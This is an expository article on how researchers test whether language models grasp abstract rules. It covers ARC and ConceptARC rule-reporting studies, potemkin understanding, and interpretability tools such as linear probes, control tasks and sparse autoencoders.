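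Gemini's rule works on the demonstrations because the top and bottom objects happen to come first in that order. Gemini's answer to the test grid was wrong, presumably because the coincidence didn't hold there. o3 also looked at size, but its rule doesn't fit all the demonstrations.

When the models received the grids as digits, o3 got 77.1% of them right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People got 73% right on their first guess. The 91% human average in the original ConceptARC results allowed three guesses. Beger and colleagues then classified the rules from a second set of runs, in which the models could also write and run Python code. The last four columns show what kind of rule accompanied the correct grids.

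| Solver | Grids correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. On this evidence, o3 was slightly better than people at producing the right grid but much worse at finding the intended rule.

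The human figure is less certain than the others because nearly a fifth of the people who got a grid right gave no usable rule. If all of them had been following unintended rules, the human total would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and leaving them out gives 9%. The experimenters also didn't keep the rules given by people who got the grid wrong, so nobody can compare the rules behind people's wrong grids with those behind the models'.

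People saw coloured pictures, while the models saw digits. A person who had to work from digits might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues accept that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had used high scores in the same digit format to claim that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that this claim doesn't follow if some of those scores depend on the digits.

### Whether an unintended rule matters

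The rule matters even to someone who cares only about results, because an unintended rule seems to be a poor guide even to the next grid in the same puzzle. In the results that Beger and colleagues published, o3's grid was right 96% of the time (264 of 275 items) when it stated the intended rule, but only 55% of the time (76 of 137) when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Gemini's figures are almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Some of this difference probably arises because models state unintended rules more often on harder puzzles.

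Some unintended rules give the right answer on every grid in a puzzle. One ConceptARC concept is about which shape lies at the bottom of an overlapping stack. For one of its puzzles, Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. This works on the demonstrations and all the test grids, so it could be recognised as unintended only because Claude stated it. For this concept, 71% of the models' rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, the highest share for any of the 16 concepts.

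It isn't always clear whether a rule is intended or unintended. In a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to turn a magenta cell black if it touches a black cell that is connected to the edge of the grid through other black cells. Something is outside a closed frame exactly when a path connects it to the edge without crossing the frame, so Gemini's rule contains a reasonable definition of "outside", although Beger and colleagues treat it as a substitute for the concept. The rule's weakness is that it works on single cells instead of objects. If a solid magenta square three cells wide lay outside the frame, the rule would turn its outer cells black but leave the centre magenta, because the centre cell touches only magenta cells.

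Beger and colleagues counted words in the rules that people and models gave with correct grids. People were much more likely than the models to use words such as "object", "shape" and "square", while the models were more likely to use "cell", "row", "value" and "neighbour". The researchers chose the words by hand and call the result preliminary.

### The same puzzles as pictures

The models did far worse when they received the puzzles as images. At the same medium reasoning effort, none of them solved more than 6% without Python. With Python, o3 could use image-processing software and solved 29.2%, while Claude and Gemini stayed below 7%.

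The models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the correct grid. o3 stated it on 40.0% of the items, Gemini on 23.5% (it solved 5.8%) and Claude on 14.4% (it solved 6.9%). On almost a fifth of all the items, o3 gave the intended rule and then drew the wrong grid. Many of the mistakes were visual, such as misjudging the size of the grid, putting an object slightly out of place or giving a colour the wrong number. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's picture answers and 77% of Gemini's.

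Strict formatting rules can also hide a model's ability. Claude's score on the text puzzles rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if we count correct grids with commas or brackets that the instructions didn't ask for. The same test can overstate a model's abstract reasoning on text and understate it on pictures.

### How far to trust a stated rule

Four judges independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and any two of them agreed about 85% of the time. That level of agreement is high enough to trust the gap between 27% and 7%, but not a difference of a few points.

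A harder problem is that a model's stated rule may not describe how it found the answer. The model outputs both the grid and the rule, and it could have produced them in different ways. People's accounts of what they did can be wrong too. The questioners who gave Clever Hans his signals would have sincerely denied it.

Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid that came with it. On the text puzzles, the rule matched the grid in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. This is a weak test for many right answers, because several rules would have given the same grid.

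The wrong answers are better evidence that o3 used the rules it stated. On the text puzzles, o3 drew about 61 wrong grids while stating an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. Its rule and grid disagreed on only about nine items in the whole set, so most of those wrong grids must have followed from the stated rules. A rule that predicts a solver's mistakes is more likely to be the rule it used. o3 could still have invented these rules after drawing the grids, but each would have had to fit the demonstrations as well as the wrong grid.

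Even an accurate statement of a rule may describe only one attempt. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the items three times, the overall rates hardly changed, but each model's rule fell in the same class all three times on only 54% to 56% of the items. So it would be wrong to say that Gemini "has" the sorting rule for the puzzle about top and bottom objects just because it produced that rule once.

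Beger and colleagues ran another experiment, which doesn't depend on what a model reports about itself. They replaced every digit in the public ARC puzzles with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. This leaves the puzzles unchanged but removes any pattern that depends on treating colours as numbers. In two runs on ARC-AGI-1, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% and from 81% to 67%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles has overfitted the model to the digit format. Another possibility is that rows of punctuation are harder for a language model to read, much as the altered alphabets may have tested counting. In either case, a solver that grasped the rules independently of the symbols would have lost less.

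The exact rates may not apply to current systems, because the three models whose rules Beger and colleagues classified date from 2025 and none ran at its highest reasoning effort.

### Potemkin understanding

When a model states the right rule but produces the wrong grid, Beger and colleagues interpret this as understanding hidden by poor visual perception. Other researchers have taken nearly the same pattern, a right definition followed by a wrong use, as a sign that the model never understood the concept.

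Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) begin *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* by asking why people trust short exams. Nobody can check whether a student would classify every possible poem correctly as a haiku or not, but people misunderstand haikus in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. Because exams for people are designed around the mistakes people make, they may miss the mistakes a machine makes.

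They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every relevant string of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of items such that:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets everything in S right must therefore understand the concept. But a model's interpretation may lie outside F_h, the set of interpretations people could have. If it matches the correct interpretation, f*, on all of S but differs elsewhere, the model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages said to be only façades. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models if models and people have the same set of possible interpretations. Strictly, it would be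 enough if people could have every misunderstanding that a model could have.

The framed-object puzzle can show how a keystone fails. Suppose people only confuse "inside" with "red" or with "smallest". A test grid with a large blue object inside the frame and a small red one outside would be a keystone, because both mistaken rules keep the red object. But in the digit format, blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3, yellow is 4 and grey is 5. The rule "keep the object with the lowest number" fits the demonstrations and also keeps the blue object. A person looking at colours would never think of that rule, so a test designed for people wouldn't exclude it.

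To look for real cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to judge whether examples were genuine, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

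The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. For judging examples, the paper reports a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing. A guesser gets half of these questions wrong, so 0.55 means the models got about 28% of them wrong.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the assumption about people is false, because students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems without understanding much. The formal argument still holds, since a keystone is by definition something that nobody can pass without understanding, but the objection casts doubt on whether definitions are keystones. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this. In a simulation, they required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, which improved its later answers only modestly.

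A bigger weakness is that they didn't give the tasks to people. They looked at examples of the models' failures and judged that a person who understood the concept wouldn't fail in those ways. But some of the tasks look hard. One was to write a three-by-three table of payoffs in which no number repeats and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. In game theory, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every production task after defining the concept correctly, but in psychology they failed only 18% and 27%. This suggests that the failure rate depends a lot on how hard the example is to build. For the psychology questions about whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a certain bias, the "right" answer was the majority opinion of three psychologists, and experts can disagree about such things.

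Another of their experiments avoids the question of difficulty. They asked a model for a true or false example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the example was genuine. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in about 32% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The LessWrong post, otherwise critical, calls this measure interesting and raises the question of whether results improve with reasoning. The experiment suggests that they may, since the answers of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were inconsistent in only about 2% of cases.

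The same two models did worse on a further test. Each model wrote new questions about a topic on which it had just answered correctly, answered them, and then graded both its own answer and a version into which it had inserted a subtle error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. On average the models' grades were wrong about 31% of the time, and o3-mini's 33%. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a topic may also approve its own mistakes. But a model can lose count of the generations without misunderstanding what a cousin is, so some of these errors may be slips. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models' understanding in use as "real but uneven", which fits these conflicting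 results better than either full understanding or the mere appearance of it.

### Five more uses of an ARC rule

Nobody can have memorised the definition of a rule made up for a single puzzle, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the idea to ARC. They added five tasks to each of the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The table shows these tasks for the framed-object puzzle.

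| Use of the rule | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a Python program that carries out the rule and works on about 300 further grids | Write a program that finds the frame and keeps what is inside |
| Classification | Judge correctly whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule | Reject a pair in which a red object outside the frame survives |
| Generation | Make up a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a new frame with objects, and the grid that should result |
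| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Restore an inside object that is missing from the output |
| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output | Draw a frame around the surviving object |

Each puzzle has one program that generates new examples and another that computes the correct output for any input, so scoring is automatic. The model does each task in a separate conversation, so it has to infer the rule from the demonstrations every time.

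The tasks provide evidence about whether a solver meets the criterion of recombination. A solver that can only turn inputs into outputs may have something closer to a fixed routine than a concept. If it can also recognise violations of the rule and work backwards from a result, it can use what it has learned for more than one purpose.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested five models twice on every puzzle. The last column is the product of a model's scores on the five tasks, which is how often it would pass all five if its successes were independent.

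| Model | Ordinary ARC answer | Weakest of the five uses | All five uses | All five if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 75.9% | 58.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 37.6% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 46.6% | 34.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 42.4% | 20.6% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 63.5% | 38.6% | 20.1% |

The models passed all five uses 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they gave the ordinary answer. Kimi had the lowest ordinary score but did about as well as Claude on all five uses, so the ordinary score doesn't even rank the models reliably.

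All the models had probably seen the public puzzles during training, so the researchers wrote 50 new ones, called P-ARC, which they think are somewhat harder. The models gave the ordinary answer to between 17% and 64% of these and passed all five further tasks on between 1% and 8%.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

A model that succeeds 80% of the time on each of five unrelated tasks will pass all five only 33% of the time, so a lower score on all five doesn't by itself show that a model uses a rule inconsistently. If a model either fully grasped each puzzle's rule or didn't grasp it at all, its score on all five tasks would equal its score on any one of them. GPT-5.4 passed all five 46.6% of the time, which is somewhat closer to the 34.0% expected if the tasks were unrelated than to the 73.6% it scored on its weakest task. Its success on one task helps predict its success on another,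 but less than it would if the model applied a single rule to all five.

A model has more chances to fail on five tasks than on one, so Beger, Yi and Mitchell compared doing five different tasks with doing one task five times. They used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks. On new attempts, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it did each task once, and in 20.2% when it repeated a single task. They conclude that testing several uses finds more failures for the same effort. However, the difference is small, and it nearly disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when they leave out generation. Most of the failures across the five tasks seem to come from ordinary unreliability, which repeating one task would also expose.

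In a related experiment, GPT-5.4 attempted ten new versions of all five tasks for each of the same 20 puzzles. It had already passed every puzzle once, but it failed at least one new version on 15 of them. The researchers had left out puzzles that its program solved with a trivial operation, such as a single rotation. So one success on all five tasks is weak evidence that a model will succeed again, except perhaps on the simplest puzzles.

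### Contradicting a correct program

One task asks the model for a program, so the researchers could run it and compare the result with the model's other answers. On the public puzzles, programs that solved all of a puzzle's own examples agreed with 99.1% of the model's correct answers on classification, generation and inversion, but with only 21.1% of its incorrect ones. Beger, Yi and Mitchell take this as direct evidence that models often give answers that contradict a rule they have correctly written down.

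The 21.1% mainly confirms that the programs were correct, since a correct program will disagree with an incorrect answer almost by definition. It would be more useful to know how often a model goes wrong after writing a correct program. The published counts show that on the public puzzles, the five models together misjudged 7% of the pairs they had to classify, and got 16% of the generated pairs and 10% of the inversions wrong. The models were therefore inconsistent, but they usually applied the rules they could state.

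On the new puzzles, the corresponding error rates were 19%, 40% and 30%. These rates come from only 128 programs, and about half of those failed when the researchers tried them on further examples, so the models had often not written the right rule. But their wrong answers matched their own programs only 17% of the time, so they weren't consistently following a mistaken rule either.

The contradictions might arise because a model has the rule but sometimes fails to apply it, or because it works out a slightly different rule in each conversation, as the repeated ConceptARC runs suggest. The scores would look the same either way. Showing the model its own program before asking it to classify or invert could distinguish the two explanations. If the contradictions then disappeared, the problem would be finding the same rule again rather than using it.

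### Effort, ambiguous puzzles and people

The models ran at low reasoning effort because testing five extra tasks on every puzzle is expensive. Turning off Claude's thinking altogether lowered its score on all five uses from 37.6% to 21.8%, so more effort might have raised the scores. All five models are also older than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. On the new puzzles, though, Claude used roughly twice as many tokens as GPT-5.4 or Gemini and still passed all five tasks on only 8% of them.

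The failures on definition don't seem to come from obvious programming errors. Only a few of the programs failed to load, and 84% of the unsuccessful ones on the public puzzles ran but returned a wrong grid. A bug can also produce a wrong grid, so this doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the rule.

The puzzles are ambiguous because more than one rule can fit the demonstrations. In one ARC puzzle, every grid is three cells wide, and the position of a grey cell in each row decides the row's new colour. An earlier program for generating examples extended this to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. The extension is consistent with the demonstrations, but a solver would have no reason to guess it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell instead used examples that stayed close to the originals. When they tried the models' programs on the broader examples, only about 3% passed. Whether a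 model counts as having the rule therefore depends heavily on which grids someone decides the rule should cover.

Ambiguity affects classification most. A pair that breaks the author's rule may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations. Models found it hardest to reject wrong answers that people had made. GPT-5.4 accepted 8% of them on the public puzzles and 47% on the new ones, and the other models did worse. Some of these human answers contain subtle slips that a careful judge should catch. Others may come from a sensible reading of the demonstrations that the author hadn't thought of, and accepting those wouldn't be a failure of understanding.

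Nobody has yet tested people on all five uses. Two or three members of the research team usually tried each new puzzle, and it stayed in the set if at least one of them drew the right output. They didn't have to classify, edit or invert anything. Most people couldn't write the program, so a fair comparison would need some other way for them to state the rule precisely. People also make mistakes, and someone who succeeded 95% of the time on each of five unrelated tasks would pass all five only 77% of the time.

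The missing comparison matters more here than for an ordinary benchmark, because the argument about potemkins depends on the assumption that a person who can use a rule in one way can nearly always use it in the others. An experiment could test this by giving the same people all five tasks for each puzzle and checking whether they tend to pass or fail them together. If people passed some tasks and failed others on the same puzzle as often as the models do, failing one task would be poor evidence that a solver lacks the concept.

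## Looking for the concept in the network's internal activity

Anyone who has a network's weights can record its activations while it works on a puzzle instead of judging it only by its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of studying these records. A researcher can start from a concept, such as "inside", and look for activity that corresponds to it, but this finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. The researcher can also break the activity into parts and then work out what each part does. This can reveal unexpected concepts, but it often produces tens of thousands of parts to interpret.

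### How to train a linear probe

The simplest common kind of probe is linear. To train one for "inside", a researcher would take these steps:

1. Collect a few thousand grids and label each object y = 1 if it is inside a frame and y = 0 if it is not.
2. Run the grids through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and record the activation vector h for each object at one chosen layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b that bring the probe's output p as close as possible to y: p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).
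4. Test the probe on objects that it did not see during training.

w · h is the weighted sum of the activations. Adding b gives a total, which σ turns into p, a number between 0 and 1 used as the probability that the object is inside. If h is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5, the total is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the object as inside. Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss over all the objects, where the loss is −log p for an inside object and −log(1 − p) for an outside one. Confident mistakes increase the average most.

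The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. The further a vector lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the object being inside. Researchers often treat this direction as the network's representation of the concept.

A more powerful probe, such as a small neural network, might score higher, but it might also find the frame and the objects by itself. A linear probe can only add up activations, so when it succeeds, the network has probably already done most of the computation needed to identify them.

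### A probe for "inside" that reads "red"

Suppose the researcher trains the probe on grids like the three demonstrations, where every inside object is red and no other object is. Suppose also that one of the network's activations is 1 for red objects, another is 1 for inside objects, and both are otherwise 0. The probe must give a high output when both are 1 and a low output when both are 0, and many combinations of weights do this. The table shows the outputs of three such probes, all with b = −2.

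| Weight on "red" | Weight on "inside" | Red object inside | Green object outside | Blue object inside | Red object outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three probes classify every object in the researcher's data correctly, and only the last two columns distinguish them. The researcher could get the probe in the top row from a network with no activation for "inside", and would still report 100% accuracy at detecting the concept.

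The accidental regularity here is in the probe's examples, whatever examples the network learned from. A researcher could therefore train a probe that detects colour even when the network has the concept of being inside. Training the probe also tends to put more weight on whichever activation varies more strongly. In the digit format, colour is written directly in the input, so it may well be the easier property to read.

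Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found a likely case of this in networks that classify photographs. They trained linear probes to detect snakes. Some were sparse probes, which could use only a few of a layer's activations. The researchers then estimated which of the network's training images had most influenced each probe's predictions. For the sparse probes, almost all the images with the highest or lowest influence scores had a honeycomb-like texture that resembles snake scales, so those probes may have been detecting scales rather than snakes. For ordinary probes on deeper layers, the most influential images showed whole snakes, which suggests that the result depends on the probe and the layer as well as the network.

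### Random labels and selectivity

A probe can also succeed by memorising. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. Each probe must give every word one of 45 tags, such as "singular noun". If the activations reveal which word is present, the probe can learn that "the" is a determiner even if the network doesn't represent determiners.

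To measure this, Hewitt and Liang created a control task in which each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. For example, "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For the linear probe, it is 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 percentage points.

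| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network was a tenth of a point better at the real tags and far better at the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from memorising words. Shrinking it to 10 hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the probes researchers were using had much more capacity than they needed.

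Others have questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* points out that real words can change their part of speech, as "love" does, while each word in the control task has only one tag, so the control task rewards pure memorisation in a way that the real one does not. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) adds that the network may contain the information needed to predict the labels even when they are random. Activations that identify each word already contain most of what a probe needs for the control task, so high accuracy there may reflect the activations as much as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of capacity or many examples then scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

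None of this would expose the probe that detects "red". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a linear probe that detects red objects would be right about every object in the researcher's grids and do badly if each kind of object had a random label. Its selectivity would be high, although it had learned nothing about position. High selectivity helps to rule out memorisation by the probe, but it doesn't show whether the probe is detecting the intended property or one correlated with it.

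### Untrained networks and better test data

Another comparison is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. An untrained network passes on much of its input in scrambled form, usually including the difference between a 2 and a 3, so a probe that detects red would probably do well there too. That would suggest that the probe's success did not depend on anything the network had learned.

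Hewitt and Liang made such a comparison by feeding ELMo's basic word vectors through a layer with random weights in place of the trained layers that combine information from neighbouring words. A linear probe on the random layer got 96.3% of the part-of-speech tags right, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. On accuracy alone, training those layers seemed to have added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 points for the random layer and 31.4 for the trained one. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe must have relied on something else to reach similar accuracy. Hewitt and Liang suggest that it used a property that emerged in training.

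An untrained baseline won't catch every shortcut. If the inside object were always the smallest, training might teach the network to compare sizes, and a probe that relied on size would then do much better on the trained network than on the untrained one.

The most direct safeguard is to use grids in which an object's colour varies independently of whether it is inside a frame. If half of the red objects are inside frames, and so are half of the objects of other colours, a probe that reads only colour will be right 50% of the time. The researcher can train a new probe on these grids to see whether the network has any information about position, or test the old probe on them to see what it was reading. This rules out only colour, so the researcher also has to vary size, distance from the centre and any other property that might distinguish the inside objects.

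When nobody can collect such data, a control task can test for the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for internal states recorded during a language model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a state into another run will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the reasoning. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states from the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. A probe that had learned only position would predict the shuffled labels as well as the real ones.

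The real probes did better in all 50 cases. The average gain in AUROC was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. In the framed-object data, the equivalent check would shuffle the "inside" labels among objects of the same colour. The red objects all have one label and the rest all have the other, so shuffling would change nothing. The two probes would score the same, and the researcher would know that the grids can't separate "inside" from "red".

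A probe that passes these checks is good evidence that the network meets the information criterion. If the same probe also works, without further training, on frames and objects of new colours and sizes, it is evidence of invariance too. But a working probe isn't evidence of use, since Lovering and Pavlick found that their networks kept naming layouts that probes could no longer detect.

### Which puzzles a model represents as similar

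For the models they had tested on ConceptARC-100, Mondorf and colleagues measured which puzzles each model represents as similar, rather than training a probe for each concept. They recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B at the bracket that closes the third demonstration, when the model has seen enough to infer the rule. They did this with eight different sets of demonstrations for each puzzle and averaged the eight vectors. Then they subtracted the average vector for all 1,600 puzzles from each puzzle's vector, leaving what distinguished that puzzle from the rest.

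The program that generated the puzzles also recorded how it built them, so each one has four labels: its layout, its selector, its action and its concept. For each kind of label, Mondorf and colleagues calculated a separation score. Take three puzzles:

- A: turn what is inside the frame green
- B: turn what is above the line green
- C: remove what is inside the frame

Puzzles A and B have the same action, while A and C have the same concept. If A's vector is closer to B's than to C's, the comparison counts as a success for action and a failure for concept. The separation score is the share of such comparisons in which the puzzle with the matching label is closer, averaged so that common labels don't dominate. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The distance between two vectors depends only on the angle between them.

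| Label | Example | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Recolour, remove or move | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | Inside and outside | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | Frames, or scattered objects | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | Whatever is inside | 57.7% | 54.8% |

In Qwen's earliest layers, puzzles with the same layout produced the most similar activity. The score for action rose from 61.6% at the start to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39, and was still 70.5% at the last layer. Eight of ConceptARC's 16 concepts are themselves kinds of action, such as "copy" and "count". With only the other eight, such as "inside and outside", the action score peaked even higher, at about 76%. The model's activity therefore reflected what a puzzle does to objects more than the idea the puzzle was designed to test.

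Puzzles with the same action may be grouped together only because they look alike. For instance, removing objects leaves emptier grids, and recolouring changes colours but not shapes. To control for this, Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles with the same kind of layout and similar grid sizes, colours and numbers of changed cells. Under the strictest control, the peak score fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. When they replaced the model's activations with a list of visual measurements, including the number and size of objects, the score was 60.0%. So visual resemblance explains some of the grouping by action but apparently not most of it, though the list may have missed some visual properties.

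This is evidence of invariance for actions, since the model represents recolouring similarly even when the scenes and the rules for choosing objects differ. The evidence for "inside" is much weaker because the selector score is only 57.7%, but a low score doesn't show that the information is missing. The separation score compares whole vectors, so it can miss a property that affects only a small part of each vector, even if a probe could read that property perfectly. The model may also determine which objects to select only later, when it processes the test grid and starts writing out its reasoning.

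The results for VARC, the small network that Mondorf and colleagues trained on the puzzles themselves, support this caution. VARC learns one vector for each puzzle and sees no demonstrations at test time, so it relies on this vector for information about the rule. Its selector score was even lower than Qwen's. Yet when Mondorf and colleagues mapped the vectors in two dimensions, puzzles that expand the edges of objects formed a cluster. Within that cluster, puzzles that act on objects inside a region were separate from those that act on objects outside it. VARC seems to group puzzles first by action and then by which objects the action applies to.

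Mondorf and colleagues say that the link between these groupings and the models' behaviour is only correlational, so they haven't shown that Qwen relies on the similarities they found. To test this, they suggest shifting a puzzle's representation towards a cluster, such as the one for recolouring, and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and separation scores both require someone to choose labels in advance. Looking at what activates each neuron could avoid this, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction in the activation space and only a few features are present at a time. Researchers call this superposition.

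A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those features without labels. It takes an activation vector h, converts it into a much longer list f in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild h from the list. In a common version:

f = TopK(E h + c)

ĥ = D f + d

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants c and d to minimize the reconstruction error, ‖h − ĥ‖². With 1,000 activations, a list 64 times as long and k = 32, the autoencoder has 64,000 entries but has to rebuild each vector from just 32. It can do this well only if each entry stands for a pattern that recurs across many inputs. Researchers call these entries latents and hope that each one corresponds to a feature the network uses.

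The latents have no names at first, and there are too many for people to describe by hand. Researchers usually collect passages of text in which a latent is active and ask a language model to explain what the passages have in common. They then test the explanation on other passages. In one test, they mark certain words in each passage and ask a language model to judge, from the explanation alone, whether those words activate the latent. A latent that was active on cells inside a frame might be named "digits enclosed by 5s".

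Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether good scores on these tests show that a network has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The autoencoders also rebuilt the activations about equally well. The scores fell close to the level of guessing only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

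This is probably because an untrained network still gives each word its own pattern of activity. An autoencoder can find a latent that is active on a particular word, and such a latent is easy to explain and test. Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, at every depth. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. If the same holds for grids written as digits, an autoencoder could find a clear latent for "red" in a network that had learned nothing.

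Other measures separate trained networks from random ones better. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, compared a trained Pythia model with its untrained version. The trained model's latents did significantly better on most tests that used human labels, including one that checked whether a few latents were enough to detect a labelled property. The untrained model's latents scored higher on another test, which measures how removing latents affects probes, but this comparison may be misleading because probes on an untrained model start from much lower accuracy. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how much each latent in a component's output changes with each latent in its input. Each output latent depended on far fewer input latents in trained networks than in random ones. Measures of what the network computes may therefore be more informative than tests of whether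 a latent is easy to describe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is devoted to further comparisons with random baselines.

Autoencoders have also compared poorly with simple probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes that read latents with probes that read the activations directly, using many datasets and stronger baselines than earlier work. It found that the advantages others had reported for latents were "illusory". Probes on latents also performed poorly when the test data differed from the training data, which is when a concept should be most useful. Autoencoders may still be useful, since even a network's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. But a researcher who already knows which concept to look for may do better with a linear probe. The reason to use an autoencoder is to find features that nobody thought to look for.

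### Chess concepts that people lack

If a network has formed a concept that no human has, nobody can label examples to train a probe, and a language model's explanation will probably miss it. Researchers have looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible future moves.

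AlphaZero shares many chess concepts with people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could recover them from the trained network. But these may not be the concepts that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards alien representations, but the deeper layers might hold the same information in a form their methods couldn't read.

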